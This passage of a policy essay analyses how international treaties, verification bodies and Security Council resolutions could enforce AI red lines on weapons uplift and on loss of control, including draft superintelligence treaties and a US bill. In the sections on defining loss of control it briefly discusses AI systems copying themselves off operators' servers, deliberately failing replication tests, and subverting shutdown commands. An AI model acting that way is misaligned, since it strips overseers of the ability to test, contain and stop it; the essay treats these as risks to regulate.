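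A new resolution could fill that in, for example by requiring states to test models for uplift before release, but any permanent member could veto it. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, several governments objected that 15 states were legislating for everyone else, and a rule about a technology concentrated in two countries would revive that complaint. Such a rule would also be easy to evade, because the committee that monitors Resolution 1540 collects reports and arranges assistance but has no inspectors.

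### The case for absorption

The strongest reason to use the existing conventions is their membership. The United States, China and the other major AI powers except Israel belong to both. A new red-line treaty might take years to reach that number of states and might never include the United States and China, which matter most. It might also be weaker, and a government that had promised never to assist anyone with chemical weapons would be unwise to replace that promise with a softer one that applied only to AI.

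The conventions also express a taboo. No government today defends biological weapons in public, so diplomats would not have to establish that the harm is unacceptable, as they still do with loss of control. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the BWC much of the credit. But the weapons are also hard to make and control, and it is difficult to separate the effect of that from the treaty's. If the difficulty helped limit their spread, AI uplift would weaken one of the conditions under which the BWC has worked, and states would have to rely more on its rules.

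Absorbing a red line into the conventions would require new negotiation on anything the treaties do not already cover, although supporters sometimes say it would require none. States would have to negotiate the full text of an understanding on necessary measures. They would probably need two, one for each convention, because a general-purpose model can help with chemistry as well as biology. The two texts would also have to be consistent, because toxins such as ricin fall under both treaties.

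### Verification under the BWC

Because the BWC has no inspectors, a party that suspects a breach can only ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Russia used both procedures in 2022 over American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation in the Council, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten members abstained. The Council would probably also fail to approve an investigation of a model on an American company's servers.

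This weakness has mattered in practice. The Soviet Union, one of the BWC's three depositaries, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. In a 1996 message to the review conference, the UN Secretary-General observed that an unnamed party had been able to acquire "a full-scale biological weapons programme".

States tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention through a legally binding protocol, which they negotiated from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence secrets and confidential business information. The first objection was plausible because a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a tiny sample and destroy it before inspectors arrive. AI companies would raise both objections again. They guard their model weights as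 trade secrets, and they could move a copy of a model much faster than a laboratory could dispose of a culture.

### What the OPCW could inspect in a model

Unlike the BWC, the CWC has a body, the OPCW, that routinely inspects chemical plants, and its member states can act by vote. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, over Russian opposition, to have the OPCW identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. If an existing body were to inspect AI systems for weapons risks, the OPCW would have the most relevant experience.

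However, its methods depend on physical evidence. Inspectors compare a plant's declaration with its equipment and records, and they can take samples. A company that bought ten tonnes of an ingredient should be able to account for all ten. Nothing similar is possible with a model, because copying the weights leaves the original intact, and examining the file cannot establish what its users intend to do with it.

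Inspectors could still do useful work at an AI company. They could rerun its tests for uplift and compare digital fingerprints of the weights to confirm that the company is selling the model it tested. They could also examine how it protects the weights from theft and what its staff do when a customer asks for help with a nerve agent. These checks would establish whether the company had followed its procedures, but they would not prove that the model gives no uplift, because someone else may know how to get help from the model that the testers could not.

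The test results would themselves be dangerous. Readers of a detailed report would learn which steps towards a weapon the model performs well, and the OPCW employs staff from many countries, some of which distrust each other. The organisation already has strict rules for protecting company secrets. It might limit the risk by reporting only whether a model had passed, but other governments would then have to trust the inspectors' judgement much more than they do when a laboratory analyses a chemical sample.

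None of this falls within the OPCW's routine inspections today. Companies have to declare sites based on the chemicals there, so an AI developer that makes no chemicals has nothing to declare. Even a cloud laboratory might not have to declare its site, because the duty begins at 200 tonnes a year for most organic chemicals outside the schedules, and a service that makes small samples for researchers would stay far below that.

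A party to the CWC can also request a challenge inspection of any location in another party's territory to resolve doubts about compliance, and only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council can stop it. The location could in principle be a data centre where a government is suspected of designing nerve agents, but no party has ever requested a challenge inspection.

### The American proposal to verify with AI

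On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, called the declaration unexpected. The United States had shown little enthusiasm for verification since it rejected the 2001 draft.

Details have been scarce. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a sceptical account on a disarmament blog, notes that the passage took up less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. The US government held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead of submitting a working paper to the BWC meetings that December. At the event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic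 DNA. He raised verification in his final paragraph but did not connect it to AI.

Some of these ideas are sensible, and screening DNA orders could make an attack harder whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. But Smith and colleagues call proposals to use AI to detect weapons programmes or verify the BWC "largely untested". They also report that public chatbots frequently misclassify products when given a country's control lists. Officials can correct a licensing mistake, but a mistaken accusation of making biological weapons could start an international crisis. Governments would also want to know who trained the system, and on whose data, before trusting it to judge them.

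The proposal would do little for an AI red line, which needs somebody to examine AI systems, because it would use AI to examine laboratories. It could even conflict with a red line, since a system able to recognise a hidden weapons programme would need detailed knowledge of how such programmes work and would therefore have to be guarded.

### The right to peaceful exchange

A rule on releasing models would also run into Article X of the BWC, which covers peaceful exchange. In 1996 the parties called the "fullest possible" exchange a legal obligation and expressed concern that the biotechnology gap between rich and poor countries was growing. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, point out that each state still decides for itself what Article X covers and what counts as compliance.

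Many developing states see export controls as a way for rich countries to keep technology to themselves. At the 1996 conference, India objected that delegates meant different things by "multilateral" guidelines on transfers. India and the non-aligned states used the word to mean universal, while some others seemed to mean a small and exclusive group. The dispute was still going on in August 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some governments wanted easier access to materials, technology and expertise, while others insisted on their authority to refuse dangerous transfers.

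An AI red line could easily become part of this quarrel. A model that helps design pathogens may also help design vaccines, and countries with weak pharmaceutical industries might gain the most from it. If American and Chinese companies could use such models at home but not sell them abroad, other governments could fairly call the rule discriminatory. A rule that restricted release equally at home and abroad would be easier to reconcile with Article X, especially if public health laboratories everywhere could apply for supervised access. Supervised access would add cost and create another way to refuse people. But the treaty protects exchange for peaceful purposes, and it is reasonable to ask for some evidence of that purpose when the technology can help kill many people.

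### The BWC working group

The parties are already negotiating ways to strengthen the BWC, though not an AI red line. In 2022 the ninth review conference set up a working group on seven topics, including science and technology, national implementation, and compliance and verification. Its mandate covers legally binding measures, but the group decides by consensus. The conference urged the group to finish by the end of 2025, and CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) records that it could not.

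The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), the chair's draft of October 2025, would create a mechanism for reviewing scientific developments and increase the BWC's support unit from four staff members to seven. Delegates have revised the text repeatedly since, and in August they agreed that temporary groups could study particular subjects. The BWC could then have its own counterpart to the OPCW's working group on AI, a group that would give the parties a common account of the evidence before they argued about a rule.

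On national law, the October draft recommended that states develop "necessary measures" against intentional misuse of biology arising from "emerging and converging technologies". This wording seems broad enough to cover AI and uses the language of Article IV, so it could lead to an understanding like the one drafted above. But under it, governments would consider their national circumstances and would not have to adopt any particular measure.

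Verification would take much longer. The draft proposed another working group to develop verification measures and report to the eleventh review conference, which the parties expect to hold in 2032. At the August session, the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, warned against processes that could not produce results before then. He had opened the session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

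By the end of that session delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the text, formally or informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). That figure overstates their progress, because governments can withdraw their agreement to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails, and the chair had set aside the hardest subjects, among them the role of consensus and economic sanctions. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors in recent sessions, but the United States also questioned legally binding verification. Delegates could not even settle how to mention the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. CBW Events describes the United States proposing to delete the reference, Iran offering to "take note" of the code and China refusing anything weaker than "acknowledge". A text that restricted the products of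 American and Chinese companies would be much harder to agree on.

The group's tenth session, the last before its mandate expires, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 and is due to end on 11 December, according to UNODA. António Guterres told delegates in a video message that AI and other tools were making biology's destructive power "more accessible", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. He urged them to agree on a report that week so that the 2027 review conference could adopt it. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

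Some delegates have privately suggested moving the work to the Geneva Protocol if the report fails. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so the move would avoid the argument about peaceful exchange. But it would not suit an AI red line, because the AI help that worries governments comes long before anyone uses a weapon in war.

### Nuclear, radiological and cyber uplift

Even if both conventions fully absorbed an AI red line, they would not cover other kinds of dangerous help, such as help with nuclear weapons. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids the five states it recognises as nuclear powers from helping countries without nuclear weapons acquire them. It does not forbid the five from having their own, so an American weapons laboratory may use AI to work on an American warhead. A red line on nuclear uplift would have to exempt such work, or those states would have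 to give it up. The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons makes no exception, but it binds none of the five. Resolution 1540 covers help for terrorists and other non-state actors.

Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and no treaty bans them as a class. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a ban in 1979, but the talks produced no treaty. A 2005 convention on nuclear terrorism requires its parties to punish people who make such devices with intent to kill or cause serious damage. An AI red line could build on that offence, though the convention has fewer parties than the BWC or the CWC and was not written to cover state programmes.

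Cyber uplift is further from both conventions, because states have never banned cyber weapons. Companies look for weaknesses in their own systems with the same techniques criminals use to break in, and many governments keep offensive tools. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001), parties agree to punish people who distribute programs "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes and intend them for that purpose. A general-purpose model would rarely fit that description. An AI company could therefore come under an international red line on help with anthrax, while its duties not to help someone attack a hospital's computers depended mainly on national law.

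## What a treaty against loss of control would have to define

Governments can ban almost anything by treaty, even if no earlier law prohibits it, as long as the treaty does not conflict with a peremptory norm. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground, although no earlier rule had set that limit. States could likewise ban loss of control over AI even though international humanitarian law mostly does not cover it, but they would have to agree on exactly what to ban.

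An existing legal foundation would still help diplomats argue for a treaty, since a government that accepts a duty to prevent cross-border harm would struggle to dismiss a rule on containing AI as unprecedented. It would also guide interpretation, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to take account of other relevant rules that bind the parties. If an AI treaty required "adequate containment" without defining it, a court could turn to the duty of due diligence, which demands more care as the possible harm grows.

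A legal foundation may also help to bind states that don't join the treaty. Treaty rules sometimes become customary law, as the ban on using poison gas in war did. In *North Sea Continental Shelf* (1969), the ICJ required state practice that was "both extensive and virtually uniform", including among the states whose interests the rule specially affects. For frontier AI, those states would include the United States and China, so a treaty that both rejected would be unlikely to bind them through custom. A numerical limit on computing would also be unlikely to become custom, because there is no basis in general law for choosing that number. A broad duty to keep AI systems containable would have a better chance, especially if it resembled a duty that states already accept.

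### Treaties about security and shared environments

Several treaties on dangerous technology owe little to humanitarian law. The argument in the preamble to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which now has 191 parties, is that nuclear war would devastate all mankind and that the spread of nuclear weapons would make it more likely. Because this argument concerns the number of nuclear powers more than the cruelty of the weapon, it was compatible with letting five states keep theirs. An AI treaty could use the same kind of argument about common security, but it could hardly exempt some states, since an escaped model would be about as dangerous whichever country had trained it.

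To prevent accidents, article IX of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of the Moon and other celestial bodies when exploring them, and to avoid harming the Earth's environment with matter brought back from space. States accepted this rule without first requiring proof of the danger. NASA quarantined the first astronauts to walk on the Moon for about three weeks, although scientists thought it very unlikely that anything lived there.

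The Outer Space Treaty does not define harmful contamination. COSPAR, an international committee of space scientists, publishes non-binding guidelines that the main space agencies generally follow. For missions to Jupiter's moon Europa, it has asked for less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the ocean under the ice. The treaty also makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires them to authorise and continually supervise those companies. A similar clause on AI would make it much easier to attribute a private laboratory's conduct to its home state.

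In December 1976 the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against modifying the environment as a weapon, known as ENMOD. American aircraft had seeded clouds over supply routes in the Vietnam War, but the negotiators also considered artificial earthquakes and tidal waves, which no army could produce. The parties promised not to make hostile use of techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" against one another. In an understanding that accompanied the text, the negotiators defined widespread as several hundred square kilometres and long-lasting as months, or about a season.

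ENMOD is an encouraging precedent for banning a technology that hardly exists yet, but it covers only deliberate manipulation of the environment for hostile use. A government whose peaceful cloud seeding accidentally flooded a neighbour would not breach it.

### Purpose, effect, capability and conduct

Drafters can define forbidden activities by their purpose, by their effect, or by a system's capabilities or a developer's conduct. The rules in the table are illustrations.

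| Method | Existing example | Sample rule on loss of control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The BWC's ban on agents without a peaceful justification | No one may build an AI system in order that it escape human control | Hardly anyone has this purpose |
| Effect | ENMOD's "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects", combined with hostile use | No one may cause a permanent loss of control | After a breach it may be too late to enforce anything |
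| Capability | The CCW's 2026 definition of autonomous weapons | No one may release a system that can copy itself off its operator's computers | Someone has to measure the capability |
| Conduct | The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests | No one may train a model above a set amount of computing without permission | The limit may be a poor guide to danger |

A purpose test works for pathogens, but it would not separate a safe AI system from a dangerous one. Two companies might train similar models to handle office work, with the same commercial aim, and only one model might escape human control. Under a purpose test, neither company would have broken the treaty. The test would cover only the rare person who released a model hoping that it would escape.

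Baker points out that rules about uses would also fail to address a loss of control over a system in a permitted application. For example, balancing an electricity grid is a lawful use, but operators could still lose control of the model that does it.

Effect tests fail for a different reason. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer's post on the forum LessWrong, discusses proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all mental tasks) by defining it as whatever could lead to human extinction. The post objects that such a rule cannot operate until the damage is done. This slightly overstates the problem, since a regulator could act on a forecast that a system *could* cause extinction. But a developer who disagreed with the forecast could not clearly tell whether the system was legal. An effect test is more useful for smaller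 events. For example, a treaty could require a report whenever a model has run outside its operator's control for an hour.

The same post recommends banning precursors, as it says nuclear treaties did with 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Nuclear inspectors use the first two quantities to plan their checks, and the missile figures come from an informal export arrangement, so none of these is a treaty ban. The NPT's own prohibition is worded broadly, and officials set the numbers elsewhere, where they are easier to revise. AI negotiators might do well to write a broad prohibition and leave the numbers to officials in the same way.

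Two readers raised further objections in the comments on the post. One said that most proposals for a ban already use limits on computing, and the lawyer conceded that the original claim was too broad. The other cited the former American ban on assault weapons, which listed in detail features that, in that reader's view, had little to do with how dangerous a gun was. An AI treaty would have the same problem if it precisely defined the wrong features.

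### The Global Call's two formulas

The Global Call's sample ban covers systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without "explicit" authorisation. This wording refers both to what a system can do and to what it is authorised to do, and it is unclear how the two relate. Any model that can operate a computer can in principle copy its own weights if it has access to them. A system that can copy itself with permission can also do so without permission, unless an external control prevents it.

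The wording could therefore either ban the ability itself or require security controls. A ban on the ability would cover most capable programming agents. A requirement for security controls would leave those agents lawful on a well-secured server, but the same model might become unlawful once a customer moved it to a badly secured one.

The formula may also cover harmless activity. Cloud services automatically start extra copies of a busy program, and nobody approves each copy. Counting a general setting as "explicit" authorisation would solve this problem, but it would also let a developer authorise almost anything in advance. The word "significantly" is no clearer. The Global Call cites forecasts, collected for a Google DeepMind evaluation in 2024, that AI could become able to replicate and spread across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median of 2027. Companies might therefore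 build what the formula forbids while states are still negotiating.

Inspectors could test whether a model can replicate itself by putting it in a sealed network and giving it the chance to set up a working copy on another machine. Success would show that the model has the capability, but failure would show much less, because better tools or instructions might have produced a different result, and a sufficiently capable model might fail on purpose.

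The termination example covers systems that people cannot "immediately" shut down after losing control of them, but it does not specify whether operators must be able to stop one running program or every copy. Requiring them to stop every copy would forbid publishing the weights of any model, even a small translation program, because nobody can shut down copies on strangers' laptops. If stopping one program is enough, a company could comply by switching off its own server while an escaped copy kept running elsewhere.

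The word "immediately" is also a problem, because switching off software that is landing an aircraft could kill the passengers. The drafters would need to allow a safe handover. Inspectors can easily check that an off switch works on a system that responds to commands, but the formula concerns a system that people no longer control, and a test cannot fully reproduce that situation.

Both examples would be easier to apply if they referred to agreed tests. A treaty could forbid companies from running or releasing a model that had copied itself to an outside computer in such a test, until they added controls that stopped it from doing so in repeated trials. This rule would miss dangerous models that passed the test, but a company could find out whether it had complied.

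### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to write such rules is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which offers a full treaty text with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. The paper models its preamble on that of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had also borrowed from that treaty, as well as from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

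One proposal defines artificial superintelligence as AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the proposal relies mainly on limits on computing, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations used for training.

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | More than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |
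| Further training of a model that predates the treaty | More than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Training a mid-sized model | 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Keeping AI chips outside monitored facilities | The equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one cluster | Prohibited |

Sixteen H100s, running at a realistic speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore train a small model without permission, but training a prohibited one would be impractical.

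Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, but they chose to limit computing because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They also wanted a rule that prevents superintelligence from being built by accident, so they found the protocol on blinding lasers too weak as a model, since it does not stop anyone from making such a laser unintentionally. Their draft still takes purpose into account, but it presumes that developers who exceed the limits without authorisation are trying to build superintelligence, so nobody has to prove their intent.

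The computing limits are very clear, but they would cover many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. The United States had set its short-lived export threshold a hundred times higher. Scher and colleagues defend the low limit as a safety margin and note that states have agreed before to accept limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of warships.

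A fixed limit also becomes looser over time, because better methods produce the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 10²⁴ operations would produce the capability that required 27 × 10²⁴ when the limit was set. They therefore also propose restricting research, including work on better training methods and more efficient chips.

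The restriction on research is the vaguest and most intrusive part of the draft. It covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI", and lets an international body decide which projects do. Once that body classified research as prohibited, scientists could not publish or teach it. The draft permits research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, if it does not advance general abilities, but a better way to train a chemistry model might well improve a chatbot too. Many countries would have to reconcile the limits on publishing and teaching with their protection of free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional.

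Verification is most convincing for large sites. Data centres with 100,000 chips are hard to hide, but Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. They also assume that inspectors mainly have to prevent new training. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. That judgement is probably out of date, since models have become far better at programming and research. If running an existing model is dangerous, inspectors have to know what the chips are computing as well as how many there are, and the draft's commentary describes finding out what they are computing as much harder.

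*Treaty-Following AI* suggests reducing compliance monitoring by building state-run AI agents that refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. This could help when a government gives an unlawful order. It would help little against loss of control, because a system that no longer follows its operators may not follow the treaty either.

The draft also has a legal problem with states that do not join. Scher and colleagues envisage sanctions against states that pursue superintelligence, followed if necessary by other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The treaty could not give its parties a right to bomb a non-member's data centres, because the UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

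### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would put similar ideas into American law, but Congress has not passed it. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. The first is an AI system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or one that developers could easily modify to reach that level. The second is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

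*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the definition as covering a system that *exceeds* human cognitive ability. The sponsors' wording is much broader because it also includes systems that *match* human ability. Read literally, it probably covers the leading chatbots of 2026, which match most people at programming, translation, exam questions and much else. The alternative criterion, about disempowerment, has the same weakness as the MIRI definition, since no laboratory can run the experiment that would show whether a system meets it.

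The bill would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The description is fair, but it does not settle whether the ban is wrong, because a rule on precursors always restricts something before it causes the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and supporters of a pause may want to restrict current systems.

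The criticism is much stronger as a point about criminal law. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Developers facing those penalties need to be able to tell in advance whether their system is legal. Some of the capabilities that a new federal agency would have companies remove are specific enough for this. For example, an examiner can test whether a model subverts a shutdown command. The criminal provision would be easier to defend if the sponsors attached the heaviest penalties to such findings and left the broad definition for the agency to use in licensing decisions.

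Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts the case for an AI agency and perhaps for a pause of some years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. The bill partly addresses this objection by making it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. If Congress passed the bill, American diplomats might bring its definitions to negotiations over those agreements, but a clause about undermining the US government would have to be removed.

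### A framework convention with protocols

If states cannot agree on definitions yet, they could start with a framework convention, a treaty of general commitments to which the parties later add more specific agreements called protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, says this may be the most workable option for AI. States that disagree about safety or about sharing the technology's benefits could join the same system early and settle the details as they learn more.

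The main cost is delay. The table uses dates of entry into force that Villalobos and Maas collected.

| Framework convention | Protocol or later agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (Vienna) | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Climate change | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate change | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biological diversity | Cartagena Protocol | 10 years |
| Biological diversity | Nagoya Protocol | 21 years |

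A protocol on loss of control would probably be useless if it came ten years after its framework convention. States can also join the convention and refuse the protocol, as the United States did when it ratified the UN climate convention but not the Kyoto Protocol. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where talks on autonomous weapons have stalled, is also a framework convention with separate protocols.

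Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. States would put precise prohibitions in the parent treaty wherever they already agree, list the remaining issues for compulsory negotiation with deadlines, and start verification at once. But states may not agree about loss of control. One red line that Villalobos and Maas suggest would ban highly advanced systems that could "undertake longer-range planning". Planning over many steps is now an ordinary selling point for AI agents, so this ban is less narrow than it might have sounded when they wrote it.

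The hybrid would work better if the treaty stated the duty and an annex held the tests and numbers. The Montreal Protocol is a good precedent for updating them. Its parties can vote to tighten the limits on substances it already controls. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries, and the change binds every party without a new ratification. The MIRI draft would allow even faster changes, because the head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay posed a security risk. The United States and China could each veto any change lasting longer.

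### A binding Security Council resolution

The Security Council could bind all 193 UN members at once, as it did in Resolution 1540 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. It would first have to find a threat to the peace under article 39 of the UN Charter. The threat does not have to come from an attacker. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. The Council could say the same of an AI system that has escaped human control, and perhaps of the risk that one will escape.

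A UN Security Council resolution would have advantages over a treaty. It needs no ratification, and under article 103 of the UN Charter the duties it creates prevail over those in other agreements, such as a trade treaty that protected exports of AI chips. The Council could also authorise sanctions or force against a state that sheltered a dangerous project, which the parties to the MIRI draft could not lawfully do on their own. A resolution without an expiry date would be hard to repeal, since any permanent member could veto the repeal.

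The same veto makes a general ban unlikely today. The United States and China would each have to accept a limit on their own companies, and if they were ready to do that, they could also sign a treaty. The Council would be most useful after such a treaty, when it could extend the limits to countries that might otherwise host the work the two had stopped.

The Council might also act after a serious incident, when governments were frightened enough to agree within days. Diplomats would then have little time to define "control" or decide which systems to cover. If states had already agreed on definitions and tests, even in a non-binding text, the Council could adopt them by reference. Otherwise it might copy whatever wording was available, and a hurried ban on AI that can copy itself could outlaw many software agents and leave their operators unsure how to comply.
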